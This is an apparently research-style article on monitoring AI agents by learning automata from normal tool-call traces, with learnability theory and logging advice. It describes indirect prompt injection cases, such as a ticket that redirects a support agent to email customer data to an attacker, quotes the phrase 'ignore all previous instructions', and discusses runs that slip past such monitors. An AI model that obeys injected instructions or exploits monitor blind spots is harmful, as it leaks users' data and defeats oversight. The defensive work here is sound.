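# Detecting anomalous behaviour in AI agents with automata learned from normal runs

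## Agents, their traces and the automata that describe them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions one after another until it finishes a task. Most of these actions are tool calls, which are requests to outside functions such as a database or a mail server. Each call contains the tool's name and some arguments (for a mail tool, the recipient and the text). The trace of a run is the ordered record of its actions. An agent with a narrow job tends to do it in a handful of similar ways, so with enough traces one can learn a compact description of the usual sequences and flag runs that depart from it. This description is usually a finite automaton, which can be drawn as a set of states connected by labelled arrows. Security researchers tried profiling Unix programs by their usual sequences of actions in the 1990s.

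### How an agent works, and how an outsider can steer it

The model itself only produces text. The software around it passes on the operator's instructions and the user's request, and the model answers with a structured tool call. The software executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model picks its next action. Then the cycle starts again. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, write the cycle as a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing the next action:

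$$a_t = \pi(h_t, G, T)$$

Here $G$ is the objective, $T$ the set of tools, and $h_t = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$ the history of earlier actions $a$ and the resulting observations $o$. The agent chooses its next action based partly on these observations, so anyone who controls an observation has some influence over that action.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker writes an instruction into something the agent will read during ordinary work, such as a web page, an email or a database record, and the model treats it as an order instead of as data. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack in 2023. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), which credits them, describes it as a mismatch of authority: whoever writes a web page may decide what it contains, but has no authority to redefine the task that a user gave the agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats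 and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker does not need access to the conversation between user and agent; filing a support ticket can be enough.

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent with three tools, for reading a ticket, writing a summary and sending an email. Its normal runs use them in that order. An injected instruction tells the agent to skip the summary and send an email to an outside address straight after reading the ticket. A filter that checks each call separately may well let everything through, because the agent has permission to read tickets and send email, and the address is well formed. But in the normal runs an email never comes directly after a read, and only a monitor that keeps track of earlier calls can detect this change in order.

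Estimates of how often injections succeed vary widely with the set-up. The survey of agent threats reports success rates above 60% on two benchmarks. For one of them, InjecAgent, *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports only 24% for GPT-4, a model from 2023. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) took injections that people had placed on the web and measured their effect in 5,200 trials with 13 models. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the structure of the page. The gap between these rates and the benchmark results is less surprising given that benchmark designers aim their injections at agents with tools, whereas much of what is on the web is generic (such as "ignore all previous instructions"), and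 the trials only asked the models to summarise pages.

### Alphabets, languages and automata

To describe traces with an automaton, we first replace each action with a label, called a symbol. The finite set of symbols is the alphabet. Agent traces need only small alphabets. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) needed between 6 and 42 symbols for each of twelve public datasets. A language, in the technical sense, is a set of symbol sequences, and the language of interest here is the set of sequences that count as normal. *FlexFringe* (2022), which presents a software package for learning automata from logs, also treats traces as words of a language and learning as the search for a model of that language.

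Suppose an agent has the tools read, lookup and close. It must read a ticket first, may then look things up any number of times, and must finish by closing the ticket. The alphabet is {read, lookup, close}, and the language contains read-close, read-lookup-close, read-lookup-lookup-close and so on. An automaton with three states can describe this infinite set. Each cell in the table below gives the next state, and a dash means that no transition exists.

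| State | read | lookup | close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: nothing read yet | 1 | – | – |
| 1: ticket open | – | 1 | 2 |
| 2: ticket closed | – | – | – |

A deterministic finite automaton has five parts: a finite set of states, an alphabet, a start state (here 0), a set of accepting states (here only state 2), and a transition function. "Deterministic" means that a state and a symbol together lead to at most one next state. The automaton reads a sequence from the start state, following one transition per symbol, and accepts it if the last transition ends in an accepting state. It accepts read-lookup-close, which takes it through states 0, 1, 1 and 2. It rejects lookup-read-close because state 0 has no transition for lookup, and it rejects read-lookup because that sequence ends in state 1, which is not an accepting state.

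Designers of agent monitors often drop the requirement that a run end in an accepting state. Cho and colleagues let every state accept, while Dang uses no accepting states and blocks any call that has no transition. This suits a monitor that must judge runs in progress, but it also means that a run that breaks off halfway passes as normal.

A probabilistic deterministic automaton keeps the states and transitions and adds numbers. In each state every symbol has a probability, stopping has one too, and together they sum to 1. *Learning state machines via efficient hashing of future traces* (2022) defines the probability of a sequence $s = a_1 \ldots a_n$ as

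$$A(s) = S(q_0, a_1) \cdot S(q_1, a_2) \cdots S(q_{n-1}, a_n) \cdot F(q_n)$$

where $S(q, a)$ is the probability of symbol $a$ in state $q$, and $F(q)$ is the probability of stopping there. In the small example, let state 1 have probability 0.2 for lookup and 0.8 for close. State 0 always continues with read, and state 2 always stops. Then read-close has probability 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, read-lookup-close has 0.16, and read-lookup-lookup-close has 0.032. A run with 40 lookups has a probability of about 9 × 10⁻²⁹. The plain automaton accepts all four alike. With the probabilities one can rank them, and the run with 40 lookups stands out.

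The evidence that a small automaton can describe the behaviour of an agent with a fixed set of tools is empirical. The automata that Cho and colleagues extracted from such agents had only 7 to 43 states, yet they could follow nearly all of the steps in traces held back from the learning. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) includes a related theoretical result, that a language model with a finite context is computationally equivalent to a finite-state machine if it chooses its output deterministically, but this is of little practical help. The states of that machine would correspond to the texts that can fill the context. With 100,000 different tokens (words or pieces of words) and room for 100,000 of them, the number of full contexts has half a million digits, so no collection of traces could be large enough to identify the machine.

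### Positive, normal and safe runs

The terms "positive", "normal" and "safe" are easy to confuse. A positive example is a run that somebody observed, a normal run is one that is usual for the deployment, and a safe run is one that does no harm.

Cho and colleagues count every observed run as a positive example, including failed ones, so a positive example isn't necessarily a normal run. If the mail server goes down for an afternoon and the agent repeats the same call thirty times in each run, all the runs logged that afternoon are positive examples, but hardly any are normal.

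A run can also be normal without being safe. Suppose a support agent copies the customer's full card number into every summary. This is harmful, but it is usual for that deployment, so a detector trained on these runs would not flag it. If the detector checks the text of the summaries, it may even flag the first run after somebody fixes the fault. Liu and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which an agent that directs patients to hospital departments sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. The run is wrong, but its sequence of calls is normal because it has occurred many times with patients who did belong there. They therefore require a normal run to pass two tests, one on the order of the calls and one on whether the calls make sense together.

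Anomalous behaviour is also not necessarily malicious. *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (Gates and Taylor, 2006) cites a 1990 study of strange traffic on a computer science department's network. The causes included a malfunctioning machine, a new protocol and a graduate student's project, and none was malicious. Gates and Taylor question Dorothy Denning's 1987 premise that people who exploit a system use it abnormally, so that abnormal use reveals them. They say detector designers also assume the converse, that abnormal activity is malicious, and they doubt both claims for computer networks. One of their reasons is that network traffic varies enormously, which matters less here because a support agent with five tools behaves much more regularly. But their point that what counts as malicious depends on local policy applies equally to agents. A military site may treat file sharing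 as an attack, while a university regards it as ordinary traffic. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as safe, because this can't be learned from the traces alone.

### Why the training runs are normal ones

Normal runs accumulate as people use an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), for example, drew on millions of interactions between people and agents. Real attacks are much harder to find. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. They searched for 3,963 telltale phrases, so they would have missed injections in unusual wording. They would also have missed an attacker who targeted one company by writing to its support desk instead of putting up a web page. The figure therefore doesn't measure the risk to a particular agent, but it does suggest that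 a builder might wait a long time to collect a useful number of real attacks.

Researchers who want labelled bad runs mostly have to make them. *TrajAD* (2026) found that existing benchmarks contained only expert demonstrations, and its dataset pairs good runs with synthetic anomalies. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark with 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal runs in each of two scenarios. Such collections are useful for testing, but as training data they cover only the attacks their makers thought of.

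*TRACE* (2026), a detector for activity on computer systems and networks, learns from benign records alone for much the same reasons: representative attack labels are hard to get, and the training set need not list future attacks. It also notes that the training data are only assumed to be benign, and that the model learns any unnoticed attacks in them as normal. Gates and Taylor thought attack-free data unrealistic outside simulations, at least for networks. They cited an arbitrarily chosen day on which 138 scanning hosts made about 8 million connection attempts at one American laboratory, more than twice the number of successful incoming connections. Even with clean data, positive examples alone cannot in general identify the language they come from, as E. M. Gold proved in 1967.

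### A support agent with 100 traces

The following invented example is small enough for the reader to check every calculation by hand. A support agent has five tools. It uses *read* to open a customer's ticket, *lookup* to fetch a record from the customer database, *summarise* to write a note into the ticket, *email* to reply to the customer, and *close* to mark the ticket as solved. The operator has kept 100 traces and assumes they are normal.

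| Sequence | Number of traces |
|---|---|
| read, summarise, email, close | 60 |
| read, lookup, summarise, email, close | 30 |
| read, lookup, lookup, summarise, email, close | 8 |
| read, summarise, close | 2 |

The two traces in the last row might come from tickets that needed no reply or from a fault that nobody noticed, and the sequences are not enough to tell which.

Most methods for learning a model begin by counting how often each action follows another. With a marker for the start and end of each run, the most common sequence contributes five transitions: start to read, read to summarise, summarise to email, email to close, and close to end. The table below gives the counts over all 100 traces, with the current action on the left and the next one along the top.

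| | read | lookup | summarise | email | close | end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| read | 0 | 38 | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| lookup | 0 | 8 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| summarise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| email | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| close | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The agent read a ticket 100 times and did a lookup next in 38 cases. It made 46 lookups in all, and another lookup followed 8 of them. Only 9 of the 36 possible transitions occurred. A count of zero can mean either that the agent must never make that transition or that it has not made it yet.

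Four new runs now arrive.

- (a) read, lookup, summarise, close. The customer had written that the problem was gone, the agent checked the account, and no reply was necessary. The run is harmless. No training trace has this sequence, although every single transition in it occurs somewhere in the table.
- (b) read, email, close. The ticket contained an injected instruction to send customer data to an outside address at once. The transition from read to email has a count of zero.
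- (c) read, then 40 lookups in a row, then summarise, email, close. The agent may be stuck in a loop, or somebody may be using it to copy the customer database record by record. The training traces never have more than two lookups in a row, yet this run too contains only transitions from the table.
- (d) read, summarise, email, close, with the email going to an attacker. As a sequence of tool names it is identical to 60 of the 100 training traces.

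Run (d) is harmful, but its symbols look completely normal. It differs from a harmless run only in one argument of one call, the recipient's address. Recording the arguments would reveal the address, but perhaps not where it came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that a flat log can show that an agent retrieved a page and later sent an email without showing whether the recipient came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

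To build a detector, developers record the agent's tool calls and decide which runs to trust as normal. They map each call to a symbol, choosing how much of the call's arguments the symbol should reflect. A learning algorithm then turns the sequences of symbols into an automaton, with probabilities calculated from counts like those in the table. Some designs add guards, which are learned conditions that a call's arguments must meet. The developers then score normal runs that the algorithm has not seen and set the alarm threshold so that the share of these runs above it, the false alarm rate, stays low enough for the people who must deal with the alarms. The detector can score each new run once it is over, or it can check every call before the call takes effect, as Dang's does, and block those that do not fit. Because tools, instructions and tasks change over time, somebody has to review the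 alarms and update the model with legitimate new behaviour.

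## What can be learned from normal examples alone

The 100 traces of the support agent contain only four different sequences, and many languages contain those four. The smallest contains only those sequences. A slightly larger one allows up to two lookups whether or not an email follows. Another allows any number of lookups, and the largest contains every sequence that the five tools can form. These languages differ in which of the new runs (a), (b) and (c) they contain. More traces might show which language is the right one. Gold formulated this as a mathematical question in a 1967 paper, and the answer depends on which languages the learner has to tell apart.

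### Gold's model of learning

In Gold's model, the learner is given a class of languages but not told which one is the target. It receives an endless sequence of examples, which Gold called a text, containing every member of the target language at least once, in any order, and nothing from outside it. After each example, the learner guesses a language. The learner can be any rule for turning the examples so far into a guess. It identifies the target in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. It identifies the class if it does this for every text of every language in the class.

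The definition concerns classes of languages because a single language is trivial to learn. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) point out in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* that a learner can succeed by guessing that language every time.

The model makes the learner's task easier by allowing unlimited time and examples, and by not requiring the learner to know when it has reached the right answer. It also makes the task harder, because the final guess must be exactly right even if somebody arranged the examples to mislead. The operator of a support agent has a limited number of traces, in a fairly ordinary order, and does not need a perfect answer. It is therefore risky to apply results from the model to the operator's problem, whether they are encouraging or not.

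### Gold's theorem, proved on an agent that repeats a lookup

No learner can identify a class of languages from normal examples alone if the class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language (Gold's theorem). The regular languages, which are those that finite automata can describe, form such a class.

The small agent with the tools read, lookup and close is enough for a proof. Let $L_n$ be the language in which the agent reads a ticket, makes at most $n$ lookups and closes the ticket. It has $n+1$ members. Let $L_\infty$ be the same language with no limit on lookups. If a learner identifies every $L_n$, we can build a text of $L_\infty$ on which it fails.

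1. Show the learner read-close again and again. Continued forever, this would be a text of $L_0$, so at some point the learner must guess $L_0$. Stop there.
2. Now alternate between read-close and read-lookup-close. Everything shown so far belongs to $L_1$, and continued forever this would be a text of $L_1$. The learner must therefore guess $L_1$ at some point. Stop again.
3. Cycle through the three members of $L_2$ until the learner guesses $L_2$, then through the four members of $L_3$, and so on without end.

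The resulting sequence contains a run with every possible number of lookups, so it is a text of $L_\infty$. But the learner guesses $L_0$, $L_1$, $L_2$ and so on, and never settles on $L_\infty$. The argument applies to any learner, however much computing power it has.

The same argument proves the general theorem. If we list the members of any infinite language as $w_1, w_2, w_3, \ldots$, the set of the first $n$ can replace $L_n$. Each of these sets is a finite language, so it belongs to the class.

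No single learner can identify both every finite language and $L_\infty$, though either task alone is easy. A learner that always guesses exactly the set of runs it has seen will identify every finite language, and one that always guesses $L_\infty$ will identify $L_\infty$.

The difficulty is that positive examples can refute a guess that is too small but not one that is too large. If the learner guesses $L_2$ and the truth is $L_5$, a run with three lookups will eventually turn up and show that the guess is wrong. If it guesses $L_\infty$ and the truth is $L_2$, every example it receives will fit, because $L_\infty$ contains every run in $L_2$. Negative examples would remove the problem. A learner that also receives forbidden runs, labelled as such, can guess $L_\infty$ until the first one arrives and from then on guess $L_n$, where $n$ is the largest number of lookups seen so far in a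 permitted run. Gold showed that a learner can identify any regular language if it receives every possible sequence, each labelled as in or out of the language.

A deployed detector has the same asymmetry. If its profile is too narrow, normal runs set off alarms and somebody complains, but nobody complains about a profile that is too wide. The operator therefore can't tell from a month without alarms whether the profile is good or accepts everything.

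### Angluin's condition

Dana Angluin found in 1980 exactly which classes escape the theorem. Every language $L$ in the class must have a finite tell-tale set, meaning a finite set $T$ of its members such that no language $L'$ in the class satisfies

$$T \subseteq L' \subsetneq L$$

In words, once the learner has seen all of $T$, no smaller language in the class can account for the examples. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, describe the learner that this makes possible. It goes through the languages in a fixed order and guesses the first one that contains all examples so far and whose tell-tale set has already appeared among them. This guess cannot be too large for long. If it were larger than the target, the target itself would be a smaller language that contains the tell-tale set, which the condition excludes. (If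 the learner has to be a computer program, there must also be a procedure for listing the tell-tale sets.)

In the lookup example, $L_\infty$ has no tell-tale set. If the longest run in a finite set has $m$ lookups, then $L_m$ contains the whole set and is smaller than $L_\infty$. Now suppose the software allows at most five lookups. Only $L_0$ to $L_5$ remain possible, and the run with $n$ lookups is by itself a tell-tale set for $L_n$. Given this knowledge of the software, a learner that guesses the largest number of lookups seen so far will eventually be right, which no number of traces could guarantee without it.

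### Languages that a short window can describe

A more general way to satisfy the condition is to assume that normality depends only on short stretches of a run. A language is strictly $k$-local, or $k$-testable in the strict sense, if it contains exactly the runs whose windows of $k$ consecutive symbols, counting the start and end markers, are all on a fixed list. The learner collects the windows in the example runs, and this collection must stop growing because a finite alphabet and a fixed $k$ allow only finitely many windows. A tell-tale set needs at most one run for each window in use.

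The directly-follows automaton, whose state is the last action alone, describes a language of this kind with $k = 2$. The support agent has 36 possible transitions, so the number of possible directly-follows languages is finite, at most $2^{36}$ or about 69 billion. Two sequences from the table of traces determine the whole automaton. The sequence read, lookup, lookup, summarise, email, close uses seven of the nine observed transitions, and read, summarise, close adds the other two. The 90 traces with the two most common sequences affect the counts but add no new transitions.

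Strictly local languages differ in how much they accept. The table below compares three window lengths on the 100 traces and the four new runs.

| Window length | Possible windows | Windows in the traces | New runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | none |
| 2 | 36 | 9 | (b) |
| 3 | 180 | 11 | (a), (b), (c) |

With windows of two, the model accepts run (c) and its 40 lookups. No directly-follows language can limit lookups to two, because if one lookup may follow another, any number may. The class is learnable because it leaves out most of the languages $L_n$ on which the learner fails in Gold's proof, but leaving them out also makes the model over-generalise. With windows of three, the model rejects run (c) because three lookups in a row never occurred in the normal runs. But it also rejects the harmless run (a), because the window lookup, summarise, close never occurred either.

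By Gold's theorem, a learner cannot in general find the right window length from normal examples alone. Allowing at most $n$ lookups requires windows of $n+1$ symbols, while allowing any number requires windows of only two, so the class of strictly local languages of all window lengths contains every $L_n$ and also $L_\infty$. Someone therefore has to choose $k$, or at least an upper limit for it, on other grounds.

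Angluin also analysed the reversible languages. The simplest of these rest on the assumption that if two beginnings of a run share one possible ending, they share all their possible endings. For the support agent, "read" and "read, lookup" can both continue with "summarise, email, close", so anything that can follow one can follow the other, and any number of lookups becomes normal. Because of the two odd traces without an email, "read, summarise" and "read, summarise, email" can both end with "close". They too must then share all their endings, so the model accepts runs in which the agent sends any number of emails before it closes the ticket. The directly-follows automaton would reject repeated emails, since no email directly follows another in the traces. In Angluin's $k$-reversible languages, the assumption applies only to beginnings that share their last $k$ symbols. With $k = 1$, the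 model no longer accepts repeated emails, and for these 100 traces it is the same as the directly-follows automaton.

A detail in how a class of languages is defined can determine whether the class is learnable. Angluin showed that a learner can identify the pattern languages, each of which contains the strings formed by replacing the variables in a fixed pattern with non-empty strings. Allowing variables to be replaced with the empty string as well gives a larger class. According to Lange and colleagues, whether this larger class is learnable was an open question for many years, until Daniel Reidenbach proved that it is not learnable for several alphabet sizes.

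### Loose statements of the theorem

Recent papers often state Gold's theorem more broadly than he proved it. Cho and colleagues write that "Learning finite automata from positive examples alone is impossible in the limit". This is true of the class of all finite automata, but not of the subclass they learn, directly-follows automata. Later in the paper, they more carefully describe the automaton they learn as the directly-follows automaton of the traces, not the automaton that generated them. The two are the same if the generating automaton is itself a directly-follows automaton.

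The paper also attributes the tractability of the problem to the small number of tools that agents use, but a small number of tools isn't enough, because the proof above needs only three and varies how many times one of them is repeated. The decision to remember only the last action makes the learning possible.

Charikar and colleagues summarise Gold in their abstract as showing that identification is impossible for "essentially any interesting collection of languages". The body of their paper adds that the collection must contain an infinite language. This condition is not sufficient, because the strictly local languages with a fixed window and the pattern languages both contain infinite languages and are learnable. "Interesting" is subjective, but both collections should interest anyone building detectors. Views already differed on what exactly the theorem shows when Johnson (2004) discussed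 its use as evidence that children are born with knowledge of language.

For a detector, the theorem means only that a profile always rests on some assumption that doesn't come from the normal runs, since no method can recover an arbitrary regular language from those runs alone. The profile can still be useful. In tests by Cho and colleagues, the learned automata rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of the sequences made by shuffling real traces. These results show that such a profile captures something about normal runs, but the tests were easy. Shuffling destroys nearly all the order in a run, while a competent attacker would disturb as little of it as possible.

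### What frequencies add

Gold's proof orders the text so that each longer run appears only after the learner has committed to a shorter limit. Runs from an ordinary stream of customers aren't ordered this way. If the runs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the absence of a sequence is evidence that it isn't permitted, called indirect negative evidence, because a permitted sequence should have appeared by now.

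In the support agent's 100 traces, another lookup followed 8 of the 46 lookups, or 17%. Eight runs reached a second lookup and none made a third. If there were no limit on lookups and the probability of another were always 8/46, the probability of this would be $(38/46)^8$, or about 22%, so the absence of a third lookup is not surprising. With 1,000 traces in the same proportions, 80 runs would have stopped at the second lookup, and the probability would be $(38/46)^{80}$, or about one in four million. The operator could then reasonably conclude that something stops the agent after two lookups.

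The conclusion depends on a third lookup being as likely after the second as a second is after the first. If the agent does one lookup for each of a customer's accounts, and only one customer in 10,000 has three accounts, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 traces would contain no third lookup, even though a third lookup is normal.

In theory, too, random sampling helps only with an assumption about how probability is spread over the permitted runs. James Horning showed in 1969 that if a probabilistic grammar generates the examples, a learner can converge on the right grammar with probability 1, even though the class of grammars is far too large to learn in Gold's model. Angluin extended the idea in 1988 to much wider classes, provided that the distribution belongs to a family that the learner can compute. Charikar and colleagues report that without such a restriction, a class that no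 learner can identify in Gold's model remains out of reach when the examples are drawn independently from an arbitrary distribution over the target language. For every learner, there is some language in the class and some distribution for which the probability of a wrong guess doesn't go to zero.

For a directly-follows automaton, which is learnable anyway, random sampling has a more practical use. It gives an estimate of how many traces are enough. Cho and colleagues assume that each of the $r$ transitions of the true automaton appears in a trace with probability at least $p_{\min}$. The probability that $N$ independent traces all miss one particular transition is at most $(1-p_{\min})^N$. The probability that they miss any of the $r$ transitions is then at most $r(1-p_{\min})^N$, which is no more than $r e^{-N p_{\min}}$. To keep it below $\delta$ it is enough to have

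$$N \geq \frac{1}{p_{\min}} \ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

For SWE-agent, a program that repairs software, the paper's estimate is 693 traces, with $r$ at 51, $p_{\min}$ at about 0.01 and $\delta$ at 0.05. The support agent has nine known transitions, the rarest of which occurs in 2% of the runs, so the guarantee requires 260 traces and the operator's 100 are too few. A new set of 100 traces from the same agent would have a 13% chance of missing the step from summarise to close.

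The formula's weak point is $p_{\min}$, because the operator can estimate it only from transitions that have occurred and may miss rarer ones that have not. A legitimate transition that occurs once in 10,000 runs raises the requirement a hundredfold compared with $p_{\min} = 0.01$. Cho and colleagues also drop any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state. Under Gold's rules, this could permanently lose a permitted transition, since a text may show the relevant run only once. It eventually does no harm if runs are drawn at random, because every transition with a positive probability recurs.

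Real runs are not quite independent draws from a fixed distribution. If thirty runs fail in the same way during an outage, they amount to one piece of evidence rather than thirty. Cho and colleagues found that dependence between traces in their data increased the number of traces needed by only about 11% on average. A change in the workload is a bigger problem. If the company starts to sell family plans and customers suddenly have three accounts each, the lack of third lookups last month is no evidence about this month.

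The assumption fails when there is an attacker. Somebody who can file tickets has some influence over which runs enter the log, and can deliberately supply examples that mislead the learner, as in Gold's proof, or add examples that do not belong to the normal language. Attacks on the finished detector are also not drawn from the distribution of normal runs. If the operator has shown that fewer than one normal run in a hundred contains an unknown transition, this limits the false alarms but not the share of attacks that use only known transitions.

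### Several guesses, or new examples instead of a guess

Recent work by Charikar and colleagues relaxes Gold's model in another way. The learner keeps a list of $k$ guesses, and from some point on the list must always contain the right one. For the lookup agent, two guesses are enough: "any number of lookups" and "at most as many as the largest number seen". In general, a class is identifiable with $k$ guesses exactly when it is a union of $k$ classes that are each identifiable with one.

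A detector can't act on such a list directly, because one guess classifies the run with 40 lookups as normal and the other classifies it as an anomaly. But the disagreement shows that the traces leave open whether the number of lookups is limited. A developer who knows whether it is can say so in a minute, and that supplies the negative information that normal runs lack.

A fixed number of guesses is not always enough. Consider an agent that may do anything except for a few forbidden sequences. If at most one sequence is forbidden, two guesses again suffice. One is that nothing is forbidden, and the other is that the forbidden sequence is the first, in some fixed order, that has not yet occurred. Up to $k$ forbidden sequences require $k+1$ guesses. If their number is finite but has no upper limit, Charikar and colleagues prove that no list of fixed length is enough. All the languages in this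 example are regular, so no list of fixed length is enough for the regular languages either. It is therefore better for the operator to write down the prohibitions than to try to infer them from normal runs.

The same paper shows that the probability of error can fall exponentially with the number of random examples for classes that are identifiable, with one guess or with several. But the constants in the exponential depend on the unknown language and distribution, so the operator can't work out from the theorem how many traces to collect.

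Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a different relaxation in 2024, which they called generation in the limit. The learner only has to produce, from some point on, members of the language that it has not seen, rather than identify the language. They proved that this is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages. The infinite regular languages form such a collection, even though Gold's theorem shows that the regular languages cannot be identified from positive examples alone.

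The explanation is that a generator can avoid runs that might not be normal. Suppose the target is either "any number of lookups" or "any even number of lookups". A generator that produces only runs with an even number is right in both cases, so it never has to determine which is true. A detector has to judge whatever runs it is given, and one of them may have three lookups. That run may be normal even though the generator would never produce it. Generated runs might serve as extra test cases for a detector, but somebody would have to check them, because the generator cannot detect when it has stopped making mistakes.

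### Do agent traces form a regular language?

All this assumes that an agent's normal runs form a regular language. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether they do depends on the memory that the software gives the agent between steps. The paper treats a trace as a sequence of pairs, each an input from the environment and the action the agent took in response. If there are finitely many inputs and actions, and everything that can influence later decisions fits into a finite set of states, then the traces with a probability above zero form a regular language. The proof builds an automaton whose states are those of the control software, with a transition wherever the software permits a step. A detector usually records only the actions, but the language remains regular when the inputs are removed from its traces.

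An agent that books flights has bounded memory if it stores only a destination, a date and a budget, each from a finite list. If it can write unlimited notes and reread them in any order, the set of its possible traces need not be regular, and many questions about its behaviour become undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case. A limit on steps, tokens or storage makes the system finite again. Real deployments have such limits, and the language model's context is also finite, so the claim that agents are finite-state systems is defensible.

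For someone building a detector, this result is weaker than it looks, first because of the number of states. With 50 destinations, 365 dates and 20 budget bands, any of which may still be blank, the booking agent has $51 \times 366 \times 21$, or about 392,000, memory states. If the software keeps the model's whole context, the number of states is the astronomical one calculated in the previous section. States also multiply when agents work together. Five agents with 20 states each have $20^5$, or 3.2 million, joint states. Using one automaton per agent requires only 100 states in total, but it can't detect anomalies in the order of actions by different agents.

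The theorem also concerns which runs are possible, not which are normal. Koohestani and colleagues assume that the model gives a nonzero probability to every step the software permits. If the software lets the support agent call its five tools in any order, the language of possible runs contains every sequence of the five tools. This language is regular, since a single state can describe it, but it includes run (b), in which the injected instruction succeeds. Normal runs are the likely ones, so a model of them must capture probabilities. Even if the process has finitely many states, an observer who sees only the actions cannot see those states, and a deterministic probabilistic automaton may then need infinitely many states to reproduce the probabilities exactly.

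How much a small automaton misses is therefore a more useful question than whether the behaviour is regular, and only data can answer it. In the twelve datasets of Cho and colleagues, knowing the previous action reduced the uncertainty about the next one, measured as entropy, by 51% to 68%, so remembering a single action captures much of the regularity. Some of the remaining uncertainty must come from earlier actions, from arguments and from what the tools returned.

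Nested calls to sub-agents are the clearest example of behaviour that a finite automaton can't model exactly. Suppose an agent can hand part of its task to a sub-agent, which can do the same in turn, with no limit on depth. The log then contains "call" and "return" markers, which must pair up like brackets in a complete run. In an automaton with $m$ states, at least two different numbers of open calls between 0 and $m$ must lead to the same state, so the state doesn't determine how many returns are still due. If the automaton accepts all the correct runs, it also accepts some with the wrong number of returns.

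A context-free grammar can describe the nesting with three kinds of rule, where $R$ stands for a run or a part of one, $a$ for any ordinary tool and $\varepsilon$ for the empty sequence:

$$R \to a\,R \qquad R \to \text{call}\;R\;\text{return}\;R \qquad R \to \varepsilon$$

The corresponding machine is a pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack that records where to resume after each return. Koohestani and colleagues show that this model fits if the stack is the only unbounded memory. It no longer fits if, for example, sub-agents share a notes file of unlimited size.

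A grammar doesn't make learning easier, because the context-free languages include all finite languages and Gold's theorem applies to them too. If the software limits the depth of the calls, a finite automaton is enough, but it grows quickly with depth. With six states per level and three levels, it may need up to $6 + 36 + 216 = 258$ states to track where every caller left off. It is often simpler to treat the whole call as one symbol in the caller's trace and learn a separate automaton from the sub-agent's own runs. The nesting then no longer matters, but neither automaton can detect when a sub-agent does something that is normal for it but wrong for its caller's task.

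## Recording runs and turning them into symbols

A learning algorithm works on sequences of symbols, but a deployed agent produces log entries with names, arguments, times and results. Whoever builds the detector has to decide where to collect these entries, which of them belong to the same run, and which differences between two calls should result in different symbols. A poor choice can make an attack undetectable by any model learned from the resulting sequences.

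### Where to record, and what

An operator can use the agent's own log or record calls at a gateway, a program that passes them between the agent and its tools. Liu and colleagues chose the gateway because confidentiality often prevents those who monitor an agent from seeing its prompts or reasoning. They extract each tool's input, its output and the order of the calls from the network traffic. Dang argues for checking calls at the gateway because the model may be following an injected instruction, and the gateway is outside the model and can still stop the call.

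A gateway records only what passes through it. It does not record requests that the agent sends directly to a service, for instance with a script it has written, and Dang excludes such attacks from the design. The gateway also does not record the conversation with the user, so rules that involve messages cannot be learned or checked from its records. The traces of Cho and colleagues include messages as well as tool calls, so their automaton for an airline's support agent contains the rule that after writing to the customer, the agent waits for an answer before it calls another tool.

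Dang stores one call per line, with the tool name, the arguments, a session identifier and a timestamp. These fields are enough for sequences of tool names and for guards on arguments. Symbols that depend on a call's outcome also require its result and an identifier linking the two. Arguments and results often contain personal data, so an operator may prefer to store derived facts instead, such as whether an email went to the customer who opened the ticket. Nobody can then recover a fact that the gateway didn't compute at the time.

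### Cutting the log into runs

Suppose two normal runs of the support agent overlap. Run 1 is read, summarise, email, close, and run 2 is read, lookup, summarise, email, close. In order of time, the log might contain:

read (1), read (2), summarise (1), lookup (2), email (1), summarise (2), close (1), email (2), close (2)

Without the run numbers, this looks like a single run with eight transitions between tools. Five of them (read to read, summarise to lookup, lookup to email, email to summarise, and close to email) never occur in the 100 traces. If the training log merges runs like this, the learned automaton will accept all five. In a busy log, read to email would soon occur by accident too, and the automaton would then accept run (b), in which the injected instruction succeeds. Dang's gateway avoids the problem at run time by keeping a separate state for each session.

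A session can contain several runs, for example when an agent works through a queue of tickets. The safer way to separate them is for the software to issue a new run identifier whenever it gives the agent a task. If the operator instead started a new run each time the agent read a ticket, an agent that opened a second ticket in the middle of the first would produce two short runs. Only a model that checks how runs end would detect that the first was unfinished.

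Parallel calls cause a different problem, because the log may show them in any order. Four simultaneous lookups in different systems can appear in 24 orders, depending on when each system answers. The order carries no information, so the simplest remedy is to sort each batch of calls by name before encoding it.

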